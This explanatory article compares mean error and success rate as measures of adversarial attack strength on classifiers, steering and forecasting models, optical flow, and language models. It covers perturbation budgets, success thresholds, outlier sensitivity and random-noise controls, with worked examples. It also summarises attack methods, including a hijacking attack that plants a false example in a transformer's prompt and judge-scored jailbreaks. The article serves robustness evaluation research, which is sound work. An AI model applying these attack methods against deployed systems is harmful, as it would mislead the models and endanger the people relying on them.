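# Mean error and success rate as measures of adversarial attack strength

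## What an attack evaluation records and how it is summarised

An adversarial attack alters the input to a machine-learning model to make the model's output wrong or to steer it to a value the attacker has chosen. Much of the research concerns images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a picture that a network correctly labels as a panda. After a very slight change to the pixels, the picture looks identical to a person, but the network labels it incorrectly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that most increased the network's prediction error, and found that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. The US standards agency NIST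 (2025) classifies such attacks as "evasion" because the attacker alters the input to a trained model, not its training.

People comparing two attacks or deciding whether a defence is worth having want to know how often the model fails and how badly. One fooled image shows only that the model can fail, so an evaluator runs the attack on anything from a few dozen to several thousand inputs, records a number for each, and summarises the results, usually as a mean error or a success rate. These two measures can rank the same pair of attacks in opposite order even when both are calculated correctly.

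### Labels and numbers

An attack on a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list, succeeds if the label changes. In an example from *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026), a network identifies a dog as a Labrador retriever with 41.82% confidence and, after a faint perturbation, as a saluki with 27.46% confidence. The evaluator can count this as a success without measuring how different the two labels are. The success rate is the number of changed labels divided by the number of pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), for example, reports that one network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples.

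Papers differ slightly in how they count a success. Zhang and colleagues compare the model's label after the attack with its label before, while *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the true label. The two counts can differ on inputs that the model already misclassified before the attack.

A regression model outputs a number on a continuous scale, so checking whether the output changed is not enough to identify a successful attack. In Zhang and colleagues' second example, a driving model predicts a steering angle from a camera image, and the perturbation moves its prediction from 0.1° to 21°. Most people would accept that as a successful attack. But a move from 0.1° to 0.2° is also a change, and almost any alteration of the pixels, including random noise, is likely to cause one that size. If every change counted as a success, nearly every attack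 would succeed on nearly every input.

Some evaluations of attacks on regression models set a threshold for the change in output and report a success rate, while others set no threshold and report the average size of the errors. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) counts an attack as successful if it shifts the predicted steering by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, and calls this limit the adversarial threshold. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) also requires a minimum deviation. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that regression has no formal definition of an adversarial attack. It takes the permitted input that moves the output furthest as the adversarial example, then reports the root mean squared error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large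 errors.

Attacks on language models raise a different difficulty, because the attacker may want the model to write something harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that "harmful" has no formal definition, which makes judging success subjective. A person or another model has to read the response and grade it.

### What goes into the record

Studies mostly write down one of three numbers for each input.

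The first is the output error at a fixed budget. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change to the input that the attack may make. It needs a measure of size, and a common one is the largest change to any single pixel value, which mathematicians call the L∞ norm. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each pixel value up or down by as much as 8 steps. (Some papers write this as plain 8, so the scale is worth checking.) Other norms measure the straight-line distance between the two images (L2) or count the altered values (L0). The evaluator lets the attack do its worst within the budget and records how far the output moved. If f is the model, xᵢ the i-th input and rᵢ the perturbation, the per-input error is

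eᵢ = |f(xᵢ + rᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|, where the size of rᵢ is at most ε.

A second kind of study fixes the outcome and lets the perturbation size vary. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes a classifier mislabel an input, and the evaluator records the size of the one it finds, dᵢ. A small dᵢ means the classifier is easily fooled on that input. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Frontiers* that dᵢ is only an upper bound on the smallest size that works, because a better attack might find a smaller perturbation. A large dᵢ may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor.

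The third number is a judge score, a grade that a person or a model gives to the response after the attack. Some judges return only 0 or 1. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the judge in this way in their analysis of attacks on language models, and the success rate is then the fraction of attacks that the judge marks 1. Other judges use a scale. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses a grader called StrongREJECT, which notes whether the model refused (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) and rates the response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the formula is

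score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2.

A refusal scores 0 whatever else the response contains. If the ratings are rescaled linearly, a compliant response rated 4 and 3 scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625.

These records do not substitute for one another. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on medical image classifiers at five budgets and logged both the success rate and the L2 size of the perturbation. The correlation between the two was 0.01 for vision transformers, one of the two model families tested. Success rates on these models were already high, averaging between 84.5% and 100% even when the attacker had no access to the target model, and this limited variation may partly explain the low correlation. Still, a reader who saw only the success rates could not have told how much the attacks had altered the images.

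### From a list to a single figure

Suppose the evaluator has errors e₁ to eₙ from n test inputs. The mean error is their ordinary average:

mean error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n.

The median is the middle error when the errors are sorted, or the midpoint of the two middle errors if n is even. At least half the errors are at or below the median, and at least half are at or above it.

The success rate needs one more ingredient, the success threshold δ, which is the error above which an attack on an input counts as successful:

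SR(δ) = (number of inputs with eᵢ > δ) / n.

The success rate SR(δ) is also an average, in which each input counts as 1 if its error exceeds δ and 0 otherwise. How far the error is above or below δ makes no difference. Plotting SR(δ) against δ gives the success-rate curve, which never rises as δ increases because a higher threshold cannot turn a failure into a success.

The same formulas work for judge scores, with the score in place of the error. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), a study of attacks on models that describe images, reports both summaries of a single set of scores. The attacker alters a picture so that the model describes it as if it were a different, target picture. A judge rates from 0 to 1 how closely the descriptions of the two pictures agree in meaning. The success rate is the share of scores above 0.5, and the average similarity is their mean. If the judge returns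 only 0 or 1, the two summaries are always equal, but the scores no longer record partial agreement.

For minimum-norm attacks the counterpart is the robustness curve, the share of inputs that the model still handles correctly at each budget:

robustness at ε = (number of inputs with dᵢ > ε) / n.

The success-rate curve and the robustness curve are easy to confuse because both count how many values lie above a cut-off. However, a strong attack raises the success-rate curve and lowers the robustness curve.

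### The budget ε and the threshold δ

ε limits what the attacker may do to the input. δ sets how much damage to the output the evaluator demands before calling the attack a success. A phrase such as "a 60% success rate" for an attack on a driving model means little until both are known.

An attack's success rate can change with the budget or the threshold even when the attack method and the model stay the same. *One Attack to Fool Them All* held the threshold on the judge score at 0.5 and reported that its own attack had an average success rate across six commercial models of 47.7% at a budget of 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. Deng and colleagues, working on driving models, varied the threshold instead of the budget, and the success rates of all five of their attacks began to fall once the threshold reached 0.3.

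Changing δ takes no new experiment if the per-input errors were saved, because successes can be recounted from them in seconds. Changing ε generally means rerunning a fixed-budget attack, because a larger budget changes which perturbations the attack finds. A minimum-norm attack avoids this, since a single list of dᵢ gives the robustness at every ε, provided the success criterion stays fixed. The mean error depends on ε but not on δ, and its main convenience is that it requires no success threshold to be justified.

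Notation varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues use δ for the success threshold, as above. Scionis and colleagues use δ for the perturbation itself, as does *One Attack to Fool Them All*. Deng and colleagues write the threshold as a capital Δ and use ε for the perturbation in some of their formulas. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking how each one defines its symbols.

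### Two attacks on ten inputs

For example, two attacks with the same budget ε might be run against a steering model on ten test images. Attack A causes an error of 1° on nine of the images and 91° on the tenth. Attack B causes an error of 10° on all ten.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 10° | 10° |
| Median error | 1° | 10° |
| Success rate at δ = 5° | 10% | 100% |
| Success rate at δ = 50° | 10% | 0% |

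The means are equal because both sets of errors add up to 100° (for A, 9 × 1° + 91°). One outlier, an input whose error is far larger than that of most others, accounts for 91° of A's total. The size of this error doesn't affect A's median, which would still be 1° if the error were 2° or 180°. Measured by the median, B is ten times as strong as A.

Which attack has the higher success rate depends on the threshold. Below 1°, both attacks succeed on every image. From 1° up to 10°, B leads by 100% to 10%. From 10° up to 91°, A leads by 10% to 0%, and from 91° on both are at zero. Two papers could therefore rank the attacks in opposite orders from the same twenty numbers if one reported only SR(5°) and the other only SR(50°).

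Real attacks rarely differ this much, but the two measures sometimes rank them in opposite orders. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, at a budget of 8/255, MPCAttack had a higher average success rate than M-Attack-V2 (34.3% against 33.2%) but a lower mean judge score (0.376 against 0.383). These gaps are small enough that chance might explain them, but a table with only one of the measures would still show one attack ahead.

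Whether A or B is the stronger attack depends on the evaluator's purpose and on how much steering error the car can tolerate. B is the natural choice if the evaluator wants to know whether an attacker can disturb the steering throughout a drive, provided that 10° is enough to matter. If the car's other systems can absorb 10°, B has achieved nothing, and A has found the one image on which the model fails badly. An engineer looking for the worst case would want to see that image first, but someone estimating an attack's effect on a typical frame could reasonably ignore it.

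## Defining the error and averaging it

The per-input error in the steering example, |f(xᵢ + rᵢ) − f(xᵢ)|, reflects several choices. The absolute value removes the direction of the change, a change of 10° counts as exactly ten times as bad as a change of 1°, and the change is measured from the model's prediction on the original input, even if that prediction was wrong. Other evaluations use different definitions, so the same saved outputs can give different averages.

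### Signed, absolute and squared errors

The signed error, f(xᵢ + rᵢ) − f(xᵢ), is positive when the attack raises the output and negative when the attack lowers it. If an attack shifts one steering prediction 10° to the left and another 10° to the right, the signed errors average 0°, but the absolute errors average 10°. The signed mean is therefore a poor measure of damage unless the attacker wants to push every output the same way.

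Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, tested such attacks on models that estimate a driver's drowsiness or a person's reaction time from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The attacker tries to raise each estimate by at least 0.2. On neural networks trained separately for each driver, the CW-R attack raised the average drowsiness estimate from 0.372 to 0.572, and another, IFGSM-R, raised it to 0.617. Here the signed mean shows that CW-R stopped almost exactly at the goal while IFGSM-R overshot it. Yet CW-R succeeded slightly more often, on 99.94% of recordings against 99.54%. Meng and colleagues judged CW-R the more effective attack, and it also altered the recordings only about a third as much.

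The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, and its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is in the original units. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) uses one formula, the adversarial L_q-risk, for both absolute error (q = 1) and squared error (q = 2). A larger q gives more weight to large errors relative to small ones. An error of 10 counts as much as ten errors of 1 when q = 1, and as much as a hundred of them when q = 2.

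The choice between mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error can change which perturbation looks worse. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared an attack with random noise of the same size on eight forecasting models and five datasets, and reported both averages. In four of the 40 combinations, the attack did more harm by one average and the noise did more by the other. For the model Time-LLM on a set of electricity-transformer readings, the noise led to the higher MSE (0.102 against 0.099) and the attack to the higher mean absolute error (0.248 against 0.231). The gaps are small and could be due to chance, but we would expect this pattern if the noise caused fewer but larger errors than the attack.

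Percentage increases in MSE and mean absolute error are not directly comparable, because MSE squares the errors. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the MI-FGSM attack raised the MSE of three forecasting models by 2.7% on average and their mean absolute error by 1.5%. Squaring explains most of that gap. If every error grew by 1.5%, the MSE would grow by about 3%, because 1.015² is 1.030.

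### The original prediction or the truth

Many evaluations measure the error from the correct answer yᵢ, as |f(xᵢ + rᵢ) − yᵢ|. For each input, this differs from the deviation used so far by at most |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|, the model's error before the attack. The two measures are therefore nearly equal for a very accurate model.

For a less accurate model, the rise in RMSE against the truth can understate how far an attack moved the outputs. In the drowsiness experiment, CW-R raised this RMSE from 0.136 to 0.237. The increase of 0.10 is only about half the size of the shift, since nearly every output had moved by at least 0.2. If the shifts are unrelated to the original errors, their squares add, which gives an RMSE of √(0.136² + 0.2²), or about 0.24.

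Perturbing a model's input can even reduce its error against the true values. Liu and colleagues found that random noise lowered the MSE of the forecasting model TimeGPT on Istanbul road traffic from 1.890 to 1.848, presumably because the noise happened to move some forecasts closer to the true values. Error measured against the original forecasts is positive whenever the forecasts change.

Optical flow is the motion of each pixel between two video frames. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, argue against using the true flow to measure robustness. Their first reason is that comparing a prediction with the true flow measures quality, which should be kept separate from robustness because the two probably hinder each other. Their second is that altering the frames changes the true flow, and the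 new one is usually unknown. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) does measure error against the true flow, and uses the unattacked prediction only when the true flow is unavailable. It assumes that the true flow stays the same because such small perturbations cannot affect the physical motion. That seems reasonable for faint perturbations, so the second reason is weaker there than the first.

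Measuring only the deviation ignores accuracy, though. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss et al., 2025), which also measures from the clean prediction, points out that a model with a constant output is perfectly robust and quite inaccurate. Saupe (2025) found a similar case in *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment*, which compares seven established methods for estimating image quality from people's ratings while screening out unreliable raters. He simulated 30 raters, added five spammers who rated at random, and repeated this on 250 datasets. The estimates from one method, LPCC, changed least when the spammers were added (by 0.018, against 0.042 for the runner-up). They were also the furthest from the true quality, with an error of 0.287, against 0.151 for the next worst method. LPCC rejected many of the honest raters, with or without spammers.

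The right reference point depends on what the evaluator is comparing. Two attacks on the same model start from the same original errors, so the deviation measures only the effect of each attack. Different models or defences start from different errors, so ranking them by deviation alone can favour a useless one. Reporting the error before the attack alongside the deviation adds one number and covers both cases.

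Classification offers the same choice, since an evaluator can compare the model's new label with either its label for the original input or that input's true label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) calls these definitions "prediction change" and "corrupted instance". It adds a third, "error region", which requires the new label to differ from the true label of the altered input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the error-region definition is typically impossible to measure because altered inputs usually have no labels.

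### The correct answer or the attacker's target

When an attacker wants one particular wrong output, distance from the truth is a poor measure of whether the attack worked, so the evaluator also needs the distance from that target output.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) report both mean error and success rate in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contains 40 pairs, each made up of a vector x of 20 numbers and a label y = w·x, where the hidden weights w change from prompt to prompt. The prompt ends with a query vector whose label the model has to predict from the pairs. In what they call a hijacking attack, the attacker replaces one or more pairs to make the model predict a chosen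 value, y_bad, for the query.

If ŷ is the model's prediction on an attacked prompt, y_clean the correct answer and B the number of prompts, the two measures are

ground truth error = (1/B) × sum of (ŷ − y_clean)²,

targeted attack error = (1/B) × sum of (ŷ − y_bad)².

Both are mean squared errors. The main results average them over 1,000 prompts and three copies of the model, each trained from a different random seed. A successful hijack has a low targeted attack error, so smaller numbers mean a stronger attack, unlike with most other measures.

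Neither error determines the other. The attacker's target is y_bad = (1 − α)w·x + αw⊥·x, where w⊥ is a set of weights at right angles to the true weights w, and α runs from 0 to 1. A perfect hijack makes ŷ equal y_bad, which differs from the truth by α(w⊥ − w)·x, so the ground truth error grows with α². A perfect hijack at α = 0.1 would therefore have a hundredth of the ground truth error of one at α = 1, and would look weak if judged by that error alone.

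The reverse happened when Anwar and colleagues transferred attacks between models. They worked out an exact formula for hijacking a linear transformer, a simplified one-layer network whose predictions match one step of gradient descent, and then gave the altered prompts to standard transformers built like GPT-2. On the linear transformer, the targeted attack error was near zero for every α. On standard transformers of different depths, the ground truth error was significant but the targeted attack error was also large, so the altered prompts made the predictions wrong without bringing them to the attacker's value.

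Whether those attacks "transferred" depends on which error is measured. Anwar and colleagues count them as failures, which makes sense because they were using transfer as evidence that two models run the same algorithm. Almost any disruption can produce a wrong answer, but two models are unlikely to arrive at the same chosen wrong answer by accident. The same results would still be a warning to someone concerned only about bad predictions.

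Schmalfuss and colleagues use both distances in their work on optical flow. They call the distance between the attacked flow and the target "attack strength", and the distance between the attacked and unattacked flow "adversarial robustness". When two attacks have the same target and budget, the one that brings the flow closer to the target is stronger.

A single extreme input can make a very good attack look poor when the error measures distance from the target. This is the opposite of its effect on an error that measures distance from the truth, where it makes an attack look too strong. For example, an attack that hits the target exactly on 999 of 1,000 prompts and misses by 100 on the last has a targeted attack error of 100² / 1,000 = 10. A second attack that misses by 3 on every prompt has an error of 9, so it looks slightly better even though it never hits the target.

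### Why the mean follows its outliers

In a mean over n inputs, input i contributes eᵢ/n. If one error grows by 1,000 and the others stay the same, the mean grows by 1,000/n. A single error can therefore raise the mean without limit, however small the other errors are.

Statisticians describe this weakness with the breakdown point, roughly the share of the data that must take arbitrary values before the summary can change without limit. Donoho and Huber defined it for finite samples in 1983. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) restates the definition by adding n − h arbitrary observations to h good ones. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction (n − h)/n at which the change in the summary has no upper limit. One arbitrary value is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/n, the lowest possible, and tends to zero as the sample grows. The median has a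 breakdown point of one half. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) says this is the highest possible value for any equivariant estimator, which here means one that rises by 5 when every observation rises by 5.

Some authors instead count the largest share of errors that can grow without limit before the summary does too, which is 0 for the mean at any sample size. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses this version and gives 0.4 for the median of ten values. When ten errors are sorted by size, the median is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth, so it stays among the ordinary values even if four errors grow without limit. If a fifth did too, the sixth value in the order would grow without limit, and so would the median.

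All this assumes that errors are unbounded. Judge scores lie between 0 and 1, so a single input can move the mean over n inputs by at most 1/n. Steering on a scale from −1 to 1 has a maximum error of 2, so a single input can move the mean error by at most 2/n. The problem is most serious for unbounded outputs such as forecasts, distances and prices.

Squaring the errors makes the mean more sensitive to outliers, because an error that doubles then contributes four times as much. The two attacks in the ten-image steering example had equal mean errors of 10°, but their mean squared errors are 829 for A and 100 for B. A's single outlier accounts for 91% of its total absolute error and 99.9% of its total squared error. Taking the square root gives 28.8° and 10°, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Schmalfuss and colleagues mention the same drawback when they choose a quantity for their attack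 to optimise, noting that the MSE is less robust to outliers than the average distance because it penalises deviations quadratically.

The mean also depends on which inputs the evaluator includes. *INTARG* (2026) studies an attacker who strikes a power forecasting system only at selected time steps. It computes the RMSE over those steps alone so that untouched steps do not dilute it. This reasonably describes the error when the attack strikes, but not the system's average error. If an attacker hits one time step in ten and causes an error of 20 each time, the mean error is 20 over the attacked steps and 2 over all of them. To compare its attack fairly with a rival that normally hits every step, *INTARG* matches their attack rates.

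### A case where the mean is infinite

An outlier in a sample may be a fluke whose effect on the average would shrink with more data. More data does not help if the distribution has no finite mean. *Robust Dual-Regularized Variable Selection under Outlier Contamination* (2026) gives the example of the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are common enough that the mean does not exist, though the median is well defined.

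The attack formula of Anwar and colleagues leads to a case of this kind. In one version of the attack on the linear transformer, the attacker draws a fresh vector x_adv from the same Gaussian distribution as the ordinary examples and gives it a false label, y_adv. The label that makes the model predict exactly y_bad is

y_adv = M(y_bad − S) / (x_adv·v).

Here M is the number of examples in the prompt, S is what the other examples contribute to the prediction, and v is a vector that depends on the query and the model's weights. The paper uses the formula to build attacks but does not calculate how large the label is on average. The derivation below is not from the paper.

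Hold the rest of the prompt fixed and let only x_adv vary. The top of the fraction is then a fixed number. The bottom is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian values centred on zero, which is itself Gaussian and centred on zero, with some standard deviation σ. Writing c for the absolute value of the top divided by σ, and Z for a standard Gaussian variable, the size of the label is

|y_adv| = c / |Z|.

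The label size c/|Z| exceeds a large value t exactly when Z falls within c/t of zero. The Gaussian density near zero is about 0.4 and the interval is 2c/t wide, so the probability is about 0.8c/t. Labels between 100c and 1,000c are therefore ten times rarer than labels between 10c and 100c, but they are ten times larger, so each range adds about 1.8c to the mean. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite. The median is finite because |Z| is below 0.674 half the time, which makes the median label size c/0.674, or about 1.5c.

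The average of any real sample is still finite, but it is unstable. Among n such labels with the same c, the largest has an even chance of exceeding about 1.15cn, in which case it alone adds more than 1.15c to the average. Increasing the sample from a thousand prompts to a million does not reduce this effect.

The result concerns the size of the planted label. On the linear transformer, the prediction equals y_bad however large that label has to be, so the targeted attack error is always zero. An evaluator would therefore get an infinite mean by averaging the size of the change to the prompt, but not by averaging the output errors.

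### Checking a mean for outliers

If the per-input errors are saved, a few quick calculations show whether a handful of inputs largely determines the mean. Results from Oei and colleagues are a good test case, although they concern natural corruptions such as blur, noise and rain rather than attacks. The researchers applied 20 corruptions to the same videos and measured how far each one moved an optical-flow model's predictions on average, in pixels. The table covers two of their nine models, FlowNet2 and GMFlow. The means and medians are theirs, and the other rows are calculated from their 20 figures for each model.

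| | FlowNet2 | GMFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 7.01 | 2.98 |
| Median error | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Share of the total from the largest 1 of 20 (5%) | 45% | 14% |
| Share of the total from the largest 2 of 20 (10%) | 74% | 28% |
| Trimmed mean, 2 values removed from each end | 2.24 | 2.63 |
| Mean without the largest value | 4.03 | 2.68 |

FlowNet2 is more than twice as unstable as GMFlow by the mean but more stable by the median. This is because rain and snow account for 74% of FlowNet2's total, and it does well on most of the other corruptions.

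The share of the total error due to the top 1%, 5% and 10% of inputs is probably the most useful of these figures, because it describes the concentration directly. If all errors were equal, the top 10% would supply 10% of the total. The share doesn't show how large the errors are, so an attack whose errors are all negligible can be just as concentrated as one with large errors. It also requires enough inputs, since 1% of 20 corruptions is less than one, and even with 1,000 inputs the top 1% is only ten.

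Reporting the median beside the mean needs no explanation, and a large gap between them clearly indicates a long tail. But the median doesn't depend on how large the errors above it are. An attack that causes large errors on 49% of inputs and none on the rest has a median error of zero.

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values from each end and averages the rest, so it uses more of the data than the median does. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives the trimmed mean's breakdown point as (⌊αn⌋ + 1)/n, where α is the share trimmed from each end and ⌊αn⌋ is αn rounded down. With 20 values and 10% trimming, the breakdown point is 3/20, so the trimmed mean can tolerate two wild values but not three. However, it deletes the attack's largest successes by design, and the choice of how much to trim is subjective. In the table, removing two values from each end puts FlowNet2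 ahead, while removing one from each end gives 4.23 against 2.81 and leaves GMFlow ahead.

The quickest check is to recompute the mean without its largest value, but this fails when there are two outliers. Excluding rain lowers FlowNet2's mean from 7.01 to 4.03, which still looks much worse than GMFlow's because snow is still included. Removing a second and a third value is worthwhile before concluding that the mean is sound.

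When published results don't include per-input data, the ratio of RMSE to mean absolute error roughly indicates how unevenly the error is spread across inputs, provided both are computed from the same errors. The ratio is 1 when all errors are equal in size and √n when all the error comes from one of n inputs. In the ten-image example, it is 2.9 for attack A, close to the maximum of 3.2, and exactly 1 for attack B.

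None of these checks justifies deleting outliers from the record, since a rare large error may be exactly what the evaluation is meant to find. Automatic rejection rules can also make the average less accurate. When Saupe let five adversarial raters optimise their scores against each screening method, the plain average with no screening was 0.372 from the true quality. Three methods from international standards did no better, at 0.373, 0.432 and 1.582. The worst of them, LPCC, rejected 93% of the honest raters. Fixing the trimming share in advance and reporting the untrimmed mean beside the trimmed one avoids most of these problems.

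The choice of summary also changes how the nine optical-flow models rank. GMFlow has the second-lowest mean error and FlowNet2 the second-highest. Oei and colleagues also report the share of pixels whose prediction moved by more than one pixel, which is in effect a success rate with a threshold of one pixel. On that measure, FlowNet2 is second best, at 18.8%, and GMFlow is last, at 40.9%.

### A random-noise control

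Even a mean error free of outliers does not show that an attack is more effective than random changes, because a fragile model may react just as strongly to both. The usual control is to add random noise of the same size to the same inputs and compute the same error. Huang, Martin and colleagues do this for models that infer the properties of stars from their spectra, comparing the RMSE under attack with the RMSE under random perturbations. *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* also uses random perturbations as the baseline for its attack.

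Whether noise is "the same size" as an attack depends on the norm. If the budget lets each pixel change by up to ε, noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε stays within the budget, but its L2 norm is only about 58% of that of an attack that changes every pixel by the full ε. Noise that changes every pixel by exactly ε, with a random sign, matches that attack in both the L∞ and L2 norms.

Meng and colleagues tested the drowsiness networks with noise more than three times as large as the CW-R perturbation. The RMSE and the average output stayed the same to four decimal places, and the success rate was 0%, so the whole effect of the CW-R attack came from the design of its perturbation.

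The forecasting results of Liu and colleagues are more mixed. For a GPT-4-based forecaster tested on Istanbul traffic, noise raised the MSE from 0.805 to 0.883 and the attack raised it to 1.417, so noise of the same size accounts for about an eighth of the increase. But noise had a higher MSE than the attack in four of the 40 combinations and tied in two more. For the model TimesNet on exchange rates, noise produced higher errors on both measures. Liu and colleagues conclude that their attack was significantly more disruptive across all models and datasets. That holds for most of the table, but the exceptions are visible only because the table includes the noise results.

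The control is also a good way to examine a single outlier. If an attack moves one steering prediction by 91°, the evaluator can add noise to that image twenty times and measure the error each time. If several of the errors are close to 91°, the model is unstable on that image and the attack contributed little. If the prediction barely moves in any of the twenty trials, the attack changed the image in a direction that random noise is unlikely to produce.

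## Choosing the threshold for a successful attack

The formula for the success rate does not specify the threshold δ. Evaluators of regression models mostly set it where the error would have a physical consequence, where it clearly exceeds the model's ordinary error, where people working on the task already call an error a failure, or where the output is close enough to what the attacker wanted. None of these criteria gives a single number by itself, and some papers combine them.

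### The threshold of 0.3 for steering

In their 2020 study of driving models, Deng and colleagues gave reasons for their choice of threshold and published enough numbers to check them. They trained three networks to predict steering angles from road images released by the online school Udacity, ran five attacks on each network, and set the threshold at 0.3 on the scale from −1 to 1.

IT-FGSM takes a few fixed-size steps that change every pixel in the direction that most affects the output. Opt runs a longer optimisation for each image, and AdvGAN trains a second network to generate the perturbations. The Opt_uni and AdvGAN_uni versions each produce one perturbation for all images.

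| Network | RMSE without an attack | IT-FGSM | Opt | Opt_uni | AdvGAN | AdvGAN_uni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 0.096 | 59.2% | 91.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Nvidia | 0.106 | 31.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| VGG16 | 0.091 | 16.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 96.3% |

IT-FGSM succeeded on 36% of images on average, and the other four attacks on 98%.

Deng and colleagues justify 0.3 partly by its effect on the car. On a road scene, they drew the paths the car would take with steering deviations of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.3, the displacement builds up until the car is clearly heading the wrong way. They also justify it by plotting success rates against the threshold, since all five success rates begin to fall at 0.3. They add that other users could adjust the threshold to their needs.

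Another possible argument for the threshold, not given in the paper, is that it is about three times each model's RMSE in the table, so ordinary prediction error would rarely reach it. The threshold is also larger than the RMSE of 0.207 that a model would get by predicting "straight ahead" for every frame.

The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks' target may determine where their success rates fall. Opt searches for a perturbation that brings the prediction to f(x) + Δ, where Δ also denotes the threshold, and AdvGAN trains its generator towards the same target. With Δ set to 0.3, neither objective rewards a shift much larger than 0.3. If Δ stayed at 0.3 in the attacks while the threshold varied, their success rates had to fall once the threshold passed 0.3, and with a target shift of 0.2 they would have fallen at around 0.2.

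For one of the paper's example images, the Epoch model originally predicts −0.042. Opt moves the prediction to 0.267, a shift of 0.309, and Opt_uni moves it to 0.674, a shift of 0.716. Both attacks succeed at a threshold of 0.3, but Opt would fail at 0.35. That failure would be little evidence of how far Opt can shift the prediction, because its goal was only a shift of 0.3. An evaluator can therefore reliably recount successes from saved errors only at thresholds up to the attack's goal. For a higher threshold, the evaluator has to rerun the attack with a larger goal.

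### Physical consequence

A strong reason to prefer a threshold based on consequences is that readers can see why the number matters. But the same output error can be harmless or disastrous depending on the situation. A car travelling at 10 m/s with its heading 5° off course drifts sideways by about 0.9 m in a second. At 30 m/s it drifts 2.6 m. If the error lasts for only one frame of a camera that takes 20 frames per second, the slower car drifts about 4 cm. The paths that Deng and colleagues drew assume a lasting deviation, but they counted successes frame by frame, so a 50% success rate could mean that the attack succeeded on every other frame or in one long stretch.

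In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) observed harm directly instead of inferring it from steering error. They painted black lines on the road in a driving simulator and looked for lane violations and crashes. Right turns were the easiest to disrupt and driving straight was comparatively robust, so no single steering threshold would have matched the consequences in every scenario.

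Each simulation took 20 to 40 seconds, so 5,000 would take roughly 40 hours on one machine. A crash is also a yes-or-no outcome, so it gives a search algorithm no measure of how close an attack came to causing one. Boloor and colleagues therefore had their attacks maximise a continuous quantity instead, such as the sum of the steering angles or the distance from the car's normal path. An evaluator could similarly run a modest number of simulations to find the steering error at which crashes become common, then use that error as the threshold for a larger set of images.

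Lane width is a simpler basis for a threshold. Some driving systems predict where nearby vehicles will go, and an attacker can drive in a way that makes such a system wrongly predict a lane change. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, count such an attack as successful only if the predicted path shifts sideways by more than 2 m on average. They chose 2 m because urban lanes are usually less than 4 m wide, so a vehicle 2 m off would appear to be leaving its lane. For attacks along the direction of travel, they use 3 m, which they say would look like significant acceleration or braking.

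The same kind of reasoning can give a much smaller number. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) assumes a lane 3.5 m wide and a car 1.7 m wide, which leaves 0.9 m on either side. It uses this figure to limit how far the attacker may move the car, but the geometry applies equally to a predicted position. If a car moves sideways from the middle of the lane, its side reaches the line after 0.9 m and its centre after 1.75 m. Either could reasonably count as leaving the lane, so a paper that bases its threshold on lane width should state which it means.

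### Tolerances customary in the task

Using an existing threshold makes results easier to compare and gives the evaluator less room to pick one that makes the results look good. But existing thresholds are usually meant to measure accuracy, so an error that lowers a benchmark score may do no harm.

Optical flow has several such conventions, and *DPFlow* (2025) notes that each benchmark picks its own. On the Spring benchmark, a pixel counts as an outlier if its estimated motion is wrong by more than 1 pixel. On KITTI, which consists of real driving scenes, the error must exceed both 3 pixels and 5% of the true motion. A 4-pixel error is therefore always an outlier on Spring, but is one on KITTI only if the true motion is under 80 pixels. *FreeFlow* (2026) attributes KITTI's use of an outlier rate to the noise in its real-world data.

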